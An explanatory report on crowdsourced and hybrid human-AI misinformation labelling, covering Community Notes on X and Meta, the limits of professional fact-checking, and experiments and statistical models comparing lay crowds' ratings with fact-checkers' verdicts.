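# Crowdsourced and hybrid human-AI misinformation labeling: how it works and whether non-expert ratings can match professional fact-checkers

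## What are misinformation labels, and why can professional fact-checkers not keep up?

A misinformation label is a warning, verdict or explanatory text that a social media platform attaches to a post that may mislead readers. Platforms have long relied on professional fact-checkers for these labels. Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who are paid to investigate claims and publish reasoned verdicts. Some platforms now ask ordinary users instead. In a crowdsourced system, lay raters (people without fact-checking training) judge posts or proposed corrections, and a formula combines their judgements into a decision about what the public sees. A hybrid system divides the work between people and machine-learning models.

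The best-documented crowdsourced system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, because X publishes the code and data. Users write short sourced notes about posts, other users rate the notes, and a note appears to everyone once enough people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system of the same name. The argument for replacing them starts from the limits of professional checking, because a small workforce examines a small part of what circulates, usually after most people have seen it.

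### Informing, warning and lowering reach

Some labels add context, such as the date of an old photograph, and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. Others give a verdict, such as a notice that fact-checkers rated the post false. A platform can also reduce a post's reach by having its ranking software show the post to fewer people, with or without a label.

Meta decides on a label's text and a post's reach separately in its professional fact-checking programme, which continues outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company sharply reduces the distribution of posts that a fact-checker rates False or Altered, and reduces it less for Partly False posts. Posts with the milder rating of Missing Context generally get a label and keep their reach, under the rules in Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. Meta removes posts only in limited cases, such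 as false claims that may lead directly to physical harm or keep people from voting.

A Community Note has less effect on a post than a False rating does. Meta promises in its public guide, *Community Notes*, that a note will not affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. So when Meta replaced fact-checks with notes in the United States, it changed who judges posts and also dropped the main penalty for posts judged false, which was reduced reach.

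### The four jobs behind a label

Somebody has to choose which posts to check, judge whether they mislead, write the explanation, and decide whether the public sees it. Systems differ in who does each job. The hybrid column below describes X since July 2025, when the company began to let outsiders run AI note writers, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). These automated accounts propose notes for people to rate, using a large language model (LLM), an AI model that can search, reason and write.

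| Job | Professional: Meta's programme outside the US | Crowd: Community Notes on X and Meta | Hybrid: X's notes with AI writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Meta's software, users' reports, the fact-checkers themselves | Contributors, prompted by other users' requests | Contributors and automated accounts |
| Judging | A fact-checker | The note's author, then lay raters | An LLM, then lay raters |
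| Writing | A fact-checker | A volunteer | An LLM |
| Deciding | Meta, following the fact-checker's rating | A scoring formula, from lay ratings | The same formula, from lay ratings |

The columns simplify what happens in practice. Software already picks many of the posts that Meta's professional partners examine, and the formula that scores notes is a machine-learning model. Separating the jobs is still useful, because a system can do one well and another badly. Volunteers may judge posts accurately but choose trivial ones, and a careful verdict may come after a rumour has stopped spreading.

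### How a professional check works

According to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), the fact-checkers in Meta's programme find some claims themselves, while Meta's algorithms flag others and users report others. To investigate a claim, a fact-checker may run a reverse image search to learn where a picture first appeared, or ask the people involved for a statement, which a volunteer often lacks the standing to obtain. The fact-checker then writes an article setting out the evidence, rates the post and publishes the article, and Meta attaches the result to the post.

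Professional rules make fact-checks laborious to write up. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute, certifies organisations that follow its Code of Principles, after independent assessors have examined each applicant. Members must disclose their funding, methods and corrections policy. They must also document every check thoroughly enough for someone else to repeat it, according to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Meta accepts only partners that are certified by the IFCN or belong to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network.

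After a fact-check is published, Meta's software looks for near-identical copies of the post and treats them the same way, so one verdict can reach many posts. Meta generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in other words, reasoning that a small change in phrasing can change whether the claim is true. A rumour that people retell in their own words can therefore spread faster than its fact-check. In the early years, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company also notified people who had already shared a false story, and it cut the reach and advertising income of pages that repeatedly shared false stories.

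### Numbers, money and delay

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group, has tracked fact-checkers since 2014 and publishes a yearly census. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026. That is more than double the total of about 180 at the end of 2016, but down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped publishing. The IFCN covers only organisations that have signed its code. In its latest survey, 141 signatories responded, or 77.5%, which implies about 180 in all.

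Most of these organisations are small. In the IFCN survey, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and about three quarters had a 2025 budget below $500,000. More than a third cut staff during the year, while fewer than a quarter added any.

Their output is correspondingly small. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 fact-checks in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. That is about 250 a day worldwide. The count includes only articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognise fact-checks, so the true figure is higher. But even several times as many would be few compared with the traffic on one large platform.

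Fact-checking organisations worry most about money, much of which comes from the platforms. In 2024 Meta's programme supplied, on average, 45.5% of the revenue of the organisations that the IFCN surveyed. In 2025 its share fell to 34.3%, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Of the organisations, 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Logically Facts, an outlet in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from both companies. Meta has formally ended its programme only in the United States. Elsewhere it renewed contracts for 2026 at reduced funding, according to press reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The platforms are thus partly responsible for the shortage of fact-checkers, although growth had already stalled by 2023, well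 before Meta withdrew.

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) starts from a list of rumours to measure how many of them professional fact-checkers miss. Studies that start from published fact-checks cannot measure this, because they leave out every rumour that nobody checked. The paper covers 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories that researchers had logged as they spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, in more than 1.8 million posts. Two of its authors searched Google for fact-checks of each story and kept only those that addressed the specific rumour, appeared after it, and came from a source with a high credibility rating and no marked political lean.

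They found 164 fact-checks, but these covered only 63 of the 135 stories (47%). They attribute this duplication partly to competition for readers. A story's popularity mattered surprisingly little to whether anyone checked it. The kind of claim mattered more: fact-checkers covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of 32 about people being unable to vote. A voter's account of what happened at one polling station is much harder to verify than a claim about vote totals, which anyone can compare with the official count.

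Speed was a bigger problem than coverage. Among the stories that did get checked, the median first fact-check came four days after the story first appeared, and for 32% of them it took more than a week. The median check came three days after the story's peak, when 79% of the posts were already out. Few people on the platform then saw the correction. Posts with links to fact-checks made up 1.2% of the conversation about the checked stories, and left-leaning users shared most of them. A label solves this last problem because it appears on the misleading post itself, so nobody has to share it, but it doesn't shorten the four-day delay.

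The study covers one election on one platform, and its strict search rules may have missed some corrections. However, the United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, so the study treats it as a favourable case. The figures are four years old, and fact-checkers have since adopted AI tools (53.3% of those in the IFCN survey had built them into their work by 2025), which may have shortened the delay. But the four-day median remains the standard figure, and Laprevotte still uses it to explain why platforms turned to crowds.

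### Distrust and the implied truth effect

Even prompt and accurate fact-checks do little for readers who distrust fact-checkers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites a Poynter study in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, thought fact-checkers were biased and distrusted their corrections. Those figures are at least five years old and cover only the United States. In the more recent IFCN survey of fact-checking organisations, 62% said their audience grew in 2025, but 65% reported harassment or threats. The growth may have come from people who already trusted fact-checkers.

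Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited bias as his reason for ending the American programme, saying that fact-checkers "have destroyed more trust than they've created". Wack and colleagues tested a version of this charge and found little evidence that a rumour's politics influenced whether anyone checked it, once they accounted for the type of claim and other features of each rumour. Before those adjustments, fact-checkers had covered 52% of the right-leaning rumours and 21% of the left-leaning ones. The sample held only 19 left-leaning rumours, too few to exclude a modest bias. The raw gap may matter more for public trust than the adjusted one, because it is the one users notice. Crowds appeal to platforms partly because a platform can balance them politically to answer accusations of bias in advance.

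Low coverage may also do harm. Under the implied truth effect, people who know that a platform labels falsehoods take a missing label as a sign that someone has verified the post. This inference is reasonable, but it misleads readers who overestimate how many falsehoods the platform catches. Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts are misleading and the platform labels 3 of those 30. Of the 97 unlabeled posts, 27 (28%) are misleading. A reader who thinks the platform catches 24 of the 30 will expect only 6 of the remaining 76 (8%) to be misleading. The labels would then have made the reader too trusting of unlabeled posts, and Allen and colleagues warn that such readers may also share more unchecked falsehoods. The same reasoning applies to volunteer-written notes as long as most misleading posts go without one.

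### Programmes since 2016

Facebook began its partnership with professional fact-checkers in December 2016, a year after the IFCN was founded. By early 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects took part, about a third of those active worldwide.

Twitter launched its crowdsourced alternative, Birdwatch, as a US pilot on 23 January 2021. At first it displayed whichever note had the most ratings of "helpful". Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that this left the system open to partisan voting, as contributors favoured notes from their own side. Twitter therefore adopted a bridging algorithm, which scores a note higher when raters who usually disagree both support it. Twitter renamed the system Community Notes in 2022, and by 2024 it was available wherever X operates.

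Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce Community Notes. It tested the notes in March and formally launched them in April, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features. TikTok has also kept its professional fact-checking partners. In the IFCN survey, 14.6% of organisations worked with TikTok in 2025, slightly more than the year before.

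On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico, Colombia and Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not publish notes or wind down fact-checking until it is confident that the system works, and it has given no date. Meta says that it already labels twice as many posts a day with notes in the United States as it did under the old programme, although Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found that notes seldom appear on the posts that professionals choose to check. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that within a day the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because note writers often draw on fact-checks. Stewart and colleagues see the greatest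 risk in languages with only one professional fact-checking organisation, because volunteers would lose the source they would have cited if it closed.

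## How is a crowd's accuracy measured, and why does averaging help?

Researchers usually measure a crowd's accuracy by comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. This is awkward because fact-checkers often disagree with one another. Allen and colleagues hired three experienced fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook had supplied as likely candidates for checking. Working independently, all three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and each gave a different verdict on the other 8.7%.

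The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on numerical scales. The correlation between two fact-checkers' scores averaged 0.62, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Agreement was lower on political articles (0.56) than on the others (0.69). Researchers compare crowds against figures like these, using the level of agreement between one professional fact-checker and others as the expert benchmark.

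Allen and colleagues discussed the first 20 articles with the fact-checkers and concluded that the fact-checkers disagreed for good reasons, not out of carelessness. Four journalists who rated the same articles agreed with each other only slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.67.

Experts also disagree about single claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience whether claims in AI-written answers about the news were true or false. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can agree about which governments have said so and still disagree about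 whether they add up to "most".

### Why fact-checking organisations seem to agree more

Studies that compare published verdicts often find much higher agreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, had examined between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 pairs and found only one real contradiction. The ratings in 98 pairs differed only because Snopes had a finer set of ratings, and in 57 pairs the two claims differed in a key detail. Another 59 pairs differed in emphasis. For example, Snopes gave a rating of False to the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up.

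*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) reports a similar result. When users had posted links to several professional fact-checks under a tweet, the fact-checks agreed 97.9% of the time on whether the tweet was misleading.

Fact-checkers agree less about how misleading a statement is than about whether it is misleading at all. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the Washington Post's ratings of Donald Trump's statements with PolitiFact's. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. But the two organisations' severity ratings correlated at only 0.45. They nearly always agreed about statements that PolitiFact called "pants on fire", its worst rating, while the Post's ratings of PolitiFact's "half true" statements looked almost random. The 0.45 probably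 understates their agreement, because the comparison covered only statements that both had faulted, and correlations shrink when the items vary less.

Earlier counts fall in between. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) summarise two of them in *FACTors*. PolitiFact and the Washington Post agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims, and five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 during the 2022 presidential election.

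The choice of claims accounts for some of the difference. Organisations can avoid claims that nobody could settle, and they seldom choose the same ones. In the data that Altuncu and colleagues collected from 39 organisations, only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims had been checked by more than one. Most checked claims are false, which raises raw agreement further. Two organisations that each called 90% of claims false at random would agree on 82% of them by chance. Unlike simple percentages, measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this chance agreement.

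Published verdicts are also rarely the work of one person. At PolitiFact, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), editors and reporters settle each rating by consensus. Organisations also read each other's work. When PolitiFact rejected a rumour about a rapper's COVID-19 vaccination, it cited a Snopes article from three days earlier. The fact-checkers Allen and colleagues hired worked alone on whole articles they had not chosen, so their ratings are a better guide to how one professional would judge the mixed material a platform sends for checking than to the quality of a finished fact-check. A crowd that matches one fact-checker has therefore not necessarily matched a fact-checking organisation.

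### Four ways to score a crowd

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across many articles. Suppose a fact-checker rates three articles 2, 4 and 6 for accuracy, and the crowd's average ratings are 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the crowd rated the worst article too high and the best too low. Correlation shows how well the crowd's ratings match the expert's in order and relative spacing, but not whether the crowd is too lenient overall.

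**Agreement with the majority verdict** is the share of articles on which the crowd reaches the same verdict as most of the experts. If two fact-checkers call an article false and one calls it true, a crowd that answers "false" gets full credit. The measure is easy to understand, but it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how scoring against a panel's majority vote can mislead. Suppose 60% of experts would call each post in a set misleading. A program that calls every post misleading agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, but it scores almost 100% against the majority vote of a large panel. The paper therefore recommends scoring against one expert at a time and averaging the scores, at least where disagreement reflects legitimate differences of judgement. Where a question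 has one right answer, and missing an obvious case is no worse than missing a difficult one, it proves that an expert panel of any size may rank two systems in the wrong order, so a guaranteed ranking requires the right answers themselves.

**AUC** ("area under the curve") is the chance that a crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article that is not true. Suppose the crowd gives two true articles 6 and 4, and two false ones 5 and 2. The true article scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC can be calculated without deciding what score counts as "true". A platform must choose that cutoff before it can label articles, however, and a good AUC does not identify where to set it.

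**Survey equivalence** is the number of lay raters who together predict an expert's rating as well as another expert does. Researchers set one expert's ratings aside and measure how well a second expert predicts them. Then they try random crowds of one, two, three or more lay raters until the crowd does equally well. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) found that one journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and that matching this took 3.4 lay raters who had each searched for evidence. The fraction means using three raters for 60% of the articles and four for the rest. The method tests lay raters and experts the same way, and its result is easy to convert into a cost. But the result depends on how many experts the crowd is compared with, since two or three journalists together are harder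 to match than one.

### Truth, offset and noise

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues explain these results with a simple model:

rating = truth + group offset + individual noise

Truth is the rating an article deserves, which nobody can observe directly. The group offset is the gap between the truth and the average rating a group would give if everyone in it rated the article. It may come from limited knowledge or political bias, and can differ from article to article. Noise is how much one person's rating differs from the group's average because of tiredness, distraction or personal quirks.

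Suppose an article deserves 6 on a seven-point scale of how misleading it is, but lay people tend to miss a flaw in its statistics and rate it 4 on average. One rater may give it 2 and another 7, but the average of a thousand raters will be very close to 4 because individual errors above and below the average cancel out. Adding more raters will not move the average towards 6, because they tend to miss the same flaw.

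Lay raters are noisier than journalists. In the group that searched for evidence, two lay raters' scores correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.65 for two journalists. But when the researchers compared the average scores of two groups of 18 lay raters, the correlation was 0.94, so averaging that many raters removed nearly all the noise.

This is why even weak raters are useful. Allen and colleagues found that a crowd of 26 did not improve significantly when they kept only the half of raters with more political knowledge, though selecting the better raters roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the expert benchmark.

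### How far averaging can go

The model makes it possible to calculate what a crowd of any size should achieve. Put all ratings on a scale where each rater's scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. One lay rater correlates with a journalist at 0.52. Averaging *k* lay raters doesn't change how strongly their scores move with the journalist's, but it reduces the random spread. The variance of the average is (1 + 0.47(*k* − 1)) / *k*, where 0.47 is the correlation between two lay raters. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of that variance gives the correlation between the crowd's average and one journalist:

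0.52 × √(*k* / (1 + 0.47(*k* − 1)))

| Lay raters averaged | Predicted correlation with one journalist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 0.74 |
| 54 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.76 |

The prediction fits the data well. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues measured 0.74 for crowds of 18. Most of the gain comes from the first few raters. Going from one rater to four adds 0.15, while going from 18 to 54 adds about 0.01. A platform that wants better labels would therefore do better to spend money on rating a second article than on adding a fiftieth rater to the first.

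However many people rate, their average rating's correlation with a single journalist's cannot pass 0.76, which is 0.52 divided by the square root of 0.47. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from unpredictable noise in the journalist's rating rather than from lay ignorance. If two journalists correlate at 0.65, then even the average of unlimited journalists would correlate with a single one at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. The crowd's 0.76 should therefore be compared with 0.81, not 1. Dividing 0.76 by 0.81 suggests that the average of unlimited lay raters and the average of unlimited journalists would correlate at about 0.94.

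That estimate is encouraging, but it depends on just four journalists and on the assumption that they are interchangeable. Because it is an average over hundreds of articles, it could also hide a few that the crowd gets badly wrong, and those may be the ones that matter most. The remaining gap does not show which group is nearer the truth. If journalists and lay raters share a mistaken belief, they will agree and both be wrong.

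The same arithmetic explains how a crowd can beat a professional even when none of its members is as skilled. The average of 18 lay ratings predicted a journalist's rating better than another journalist's rating did (0.74 against 0.65) because the noise in the lay ratings had averaged out, while the noise in the single journalist's rating remained. Averaging also helps professionals: three journalists together reached 0.73, about the same as the 18 lay raters. The formula implies that a large enough panel of journalists would beat a lay crowd of any size.

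### Condorcet's jury theorem and independence

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting groups in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse.

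The independence condition seldom holds for misinformation, because people read the same headlines and share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose that for nine posts in ten, each voter has a 65% chance of being right. The tenth post contains a convincing fake photograph, and only 15% of voters see through it. The average voter is right 60% of the time. A huge crowd will be right about the nine posts and wrong about the tenth, so its accuracy stops at 90%. Like a group offset in the rating model, the fake photograph pushes everyone in the same direction, so extra votes cannot correct the error.

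In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. In fact-checking, for example, giving everyone the same good evidence makes each person more competent but also makes their remaining mistakes more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

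Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues saw signs of this tension when they gave some lay raters links that other raters had found, while others searched for themselves. Individual raters in both groups predicted a journalist's judgment about equally well (0.52). Those given shared links agreed with each other more, at about 0.51 on a measure close to the one that gave 0.47 above. Putting 0.51 into the formula lowers the ceiling from 0.76 to 0.73, which is roughly what three journalists achieve. In the experiment, even 54 raters with shared links fell short of three journalists, while about 15 who had searched separately matched them. The researchers suspect that the shared links led people into the same errors. Strong agreement among raters is therefore not always a good sign for a platform, because people who have all seen the same evidence add less information than their number suggests.

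## Do lay crowds match professional fact-checkers in experiments?

In experiments, the average rating of roughly a dozen lay people often comes close to the rating of one professional fact-checker. Whether the crowd does worse, equally well or better depends on what the raters see, whether they look for evidence and how new the article is. Most of what researchers know comes from three American teams that collected ratings mainly in late 2019 and early 2020. Facebook sponsored workshops where the teams compared designs, supplied the articles for one study and paid for another. The teams still reached different conclusions. One team also collected ratings of the other two teams' articles, and its results help to explain the differences.

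### Judging by the headline

Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 20 of the 207 articles from Facebook. Half the raters saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's web address. Raters answered seven questions about qualities such as accuracy, trustworthiness and bias, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. A rating took 36 seconds on average, while the three fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes researching each article.

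Facebook's software had favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, were spreading widely, or showed signs of being false, such as comments from disbelieving readers. The researchers dropped 299 of the original 796 articles because the headline and opening lines made no factual claim, so their results don't cover articles that mislead only later in the text.

They then drew politically balanced crowds of different sizes from the ratings. When raters saw the publisher, the average rating of 8 people correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. The fact-checkers correlated with each other at 0.62, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 raters to get that close (0.57). A crowd of 22 who saw the publisher reached 0.66, significantly above the fact-checkers' 0.62. Researchers still cite this result as showing that a dozen lay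 people can match professionals, including in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a paper about the volunteers who rate notes on X.

This comparison favours the crowd, however, because the researchers scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against one colleague. An average is easier to match because some of the individual noise cancels out. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, the average of three has a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3, or about 0.75. A crowd that correlates with that average at 0.66 should then correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.66 × √0.75, or 0.57, which is below 0.62. Resnick and colleagues found the like-for-like comparison in the appendix to the headline study, where even fifty lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker. So a crowd that reads only headlines comes close to a professional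 but doesn't quite match one.

The researchers also tested whether the crowd could separate true articles from the rest, using the fact-checkers' majority verdict as the correct answer. The AUC levelled off at 0.86 with 26 raters who saw the publisher, and at 0.83 when raters did not see it. It was 0.90 to 0.92 for the 102 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the other 105. Some of that drop is due to less reliable verdicts on the disputed articles, since a different third fact-checker could easily have reversed a two-to-one decision.

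A platform needs verdicts as well as rankings, and the crowd's verdicts were wrong more often than you might expect from the AUC. With the best available cutoff, 26 raters gave the right verdict on 82.6% of the articles on which professionals were unanimous and 74.2% of those on which they disagreed.

The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others. It looked especially good on politics only because the fact-checkers agreed less among themselves there, which lowered the benchmark.

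Allen and colleagues could not check how Facebook had chosen the articles and acknowledged that the company might have supplied easy ones. To test this, they applied the same method to headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study. The crowd did substantially better on those, so the Facebook articles were at least harder than the material usually used in experiments.

### Judging new stories within three days

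*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on newly published articles, because a platform would want a verdict while a story is still spreading. Every day the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear lean. Earlier research had identified these sites as publishers of false stories, though many of their articles are true. About 90 American adults and six professional fact-checkers read each article in full and judged it within 72 hours of publication. The study covered 135 articles and 12,883 lay judgements.

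No published fact-checks existed yet for most of these stories, so the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer. One fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time, and this was the expert benchmark. To see how crowd size mattered, the team built many crowds of one to 25 people out of the responses, as CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* explains. (CSMaP is the Center for Social Media and Politics at New York University, where the team worked.)

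Simple rules, such as taking the crowd's most common answer, classified less than 63% of the articles correctly. Crowds limited to people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The team then trained machine-learning models to predict the fact-checkers' verdict from the crowd's answers. Most did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using 10 with high political knowledge. The benchmark on the same articles was 69.4%.

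A gap of 1.4 points is small, but Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, warn that the benchmark may be too low. To save money, the study had its fact-checkers do only internet research. They expect that fact-checkers who did a full professional check, which can include calling the people involved, would agree more often.

### What searching for evidence adds

Resnick and colleagues tested whether lay raters do better when they have to look beyond the article. One group only skimmed the article for about a minute. A second group also searched the web for up to five minutes for both supporting and challenging evidence, and pasted in the most convincing link. A third group looked at up to four links that the searchers had found. The study used 368 articles: the Facebook articles plus a wider version of the second collection that also included mainstream news. Each article received 54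 lay ratings in each of the three conditions, with equal numbers from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists, who also had to search for evidence, rated the same articles.

The table shows how many lay raters it took to predict a journalist's rating as well as one, two or three other journalists did.

| What the lay raters did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
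|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmed the article | 7.7 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for themselves | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed other people's links | 3.8 | 13.6 | More than 54 |

Searching made a large difference, but the exact numbers are uncertain. When the researchers recalculated the figure of 15.2 on 500 random resamples of the articles, it ranged from about 8 to 53. But seven searchers beat one journalist in every resample, and 54 searchers beat three journalists in 97% of them.

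Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed other people's links. The correlation between the two sides' average ratings was 0.82 for skimmers, 0.88 for searchers and 0.90 for people with shared links. But large groups gained less from shared links than from separate searches. A single rater with shared links did slightly better than a single searcher in 72% of the resamples, while groups of five searchers did better than groups of five with shared links in 98%.

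The likely reason is that people who read the same pages make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Raters often saw fewer than four links, because the same link was popular with both liberals and conservatives. The researchers suspect that raters would do best if they searched for themselves and also saw links from people of other political views.

Two details weaken the case for searching. First, the searchers may have been better raters to begin with. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those assigned to skim, so the test may have removed careless people. Second, there is little evidence from the experiment that searching makes a crowd more accurate on political news, though the sample was only 109 political articles from Facebook. It took about 15 lay raters to match two journalists on these articles, whether the raters searched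 or skimmed, and one rater's correlation with a journalist was 0.43 for searchers and 0.42 for skimmers. Searching did raise the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings, from 0.69 to 0.81.

### Why the experiments disagree

Sanderson and Tucker proposed three explanations for why their team's results differed from the headline study's: which articles were chosen, how recent they were, and whether raters saw the headline or the full text. The later experiment tested the choice of articles directly and the difference between headline and full text only loosely. It did not settle whether recency mattered.

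Resnick and colleagues ran one procedure on both collections and got broadly similar results, though the articles from low-quality sites were harder. On the 98 of those that Godel's team had analysed, the ratings of a lay person who only skimmed correlated with a journalist's at 0.28, compared with 0.47 on the Facebook articles. Matching one journalist took about 16 skimmers, twice as many as on the Facebook articles, but only four lay people who searched on either set. The journalists also agreed less about the low-quality sites, which lowered the benchmark. Harder articles could explain part of the poor result for crowds that only read, but a crowd can still match a journalist on them.

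Whether raters read headlines or full articles probably cannot explain the conflict. More text seems to help, yet people who read full articles in the fast experiment did worse than those who read only headlines in the other. When Resnick and colleagues had lay people skim the full Facebook articles, about eight of them matched one journalist, while fifty headline readers had fallen just short of one fact-checker. However, these two groups also answered different questions and faced different entry tests, so this comparison between studies is not a controlled test.

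None of the three experiments tested whether crowds match journalists less well on fresh articles. The fast experiment collected ratings within three days, while many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, by which time corrections had often appeared. Resnick and colleagues collected new ratings of the low-quality-site articles weeks or months late, and their crowds compared better with journalists than the original ones had. Freshness could explain the difference, but the raters and instructions had changed too. *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) is somewhat encouraging because its crowd workers accurately judged recent statements about COVID-19, though individual statements are easier to search for than whole articles. A proper test would have lay people and journalists rate the same articles in the first days and again months later.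 This matters because a crowd that is reliable only after corrections have appeared can save fact-checkers work but cannot get misinformation labeled sooner.

The scoring may also explain some of the conflict. After correction for the easier target, the headline study's crowds do slightly worse than one fact-checker, which brings the two results closer together. Resnick and colleagues found a different problem in the fast experiment. It scored the crowd against the whole panel of fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only the rest of the panel. A smaller panel's verdict is less stable, so the fact-checkers' benchmark was probably too low and the crowd's real shortfall larger. However, the study's method of breaking ties could have raised the benchmark.

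Chance could explain much of the rest. In the fast experiment, a random crowd of 25 was right about 62% of the time and the single fact-checker about 69%, a difference of roughly nine articles out of 135. Resnick and colleagues calculated that even if both were truly right 65% of the time, each score could easily come out 8 points too high or too low. They also note that their raters were unusually careful, because they had passed a test of political knowledge and could lose access to the work. No one has tested how much this care contributed.

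### When searching misleads

Later experiments seem to contradict the finding that searching helps. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that people who searched online about a false story became more likely to believe it. Six of the seven researchers behind the fast crowd experiment ran the study. They chose popular new articles in a similar way and had six fact-checkers judge them.

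In the first experiment, 3,006 Americans judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online first. Encouragement raised the chance of rating a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The effect was about the same size when new people judged the same articles three to six months later and when the articles were about COVID-19.

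In the fifth experiment, one group had to search on Google while a browser plug-in logged the results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in the results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief increased among people who saw unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This last finding is a correlation, since people's own choices affected the results they saw.

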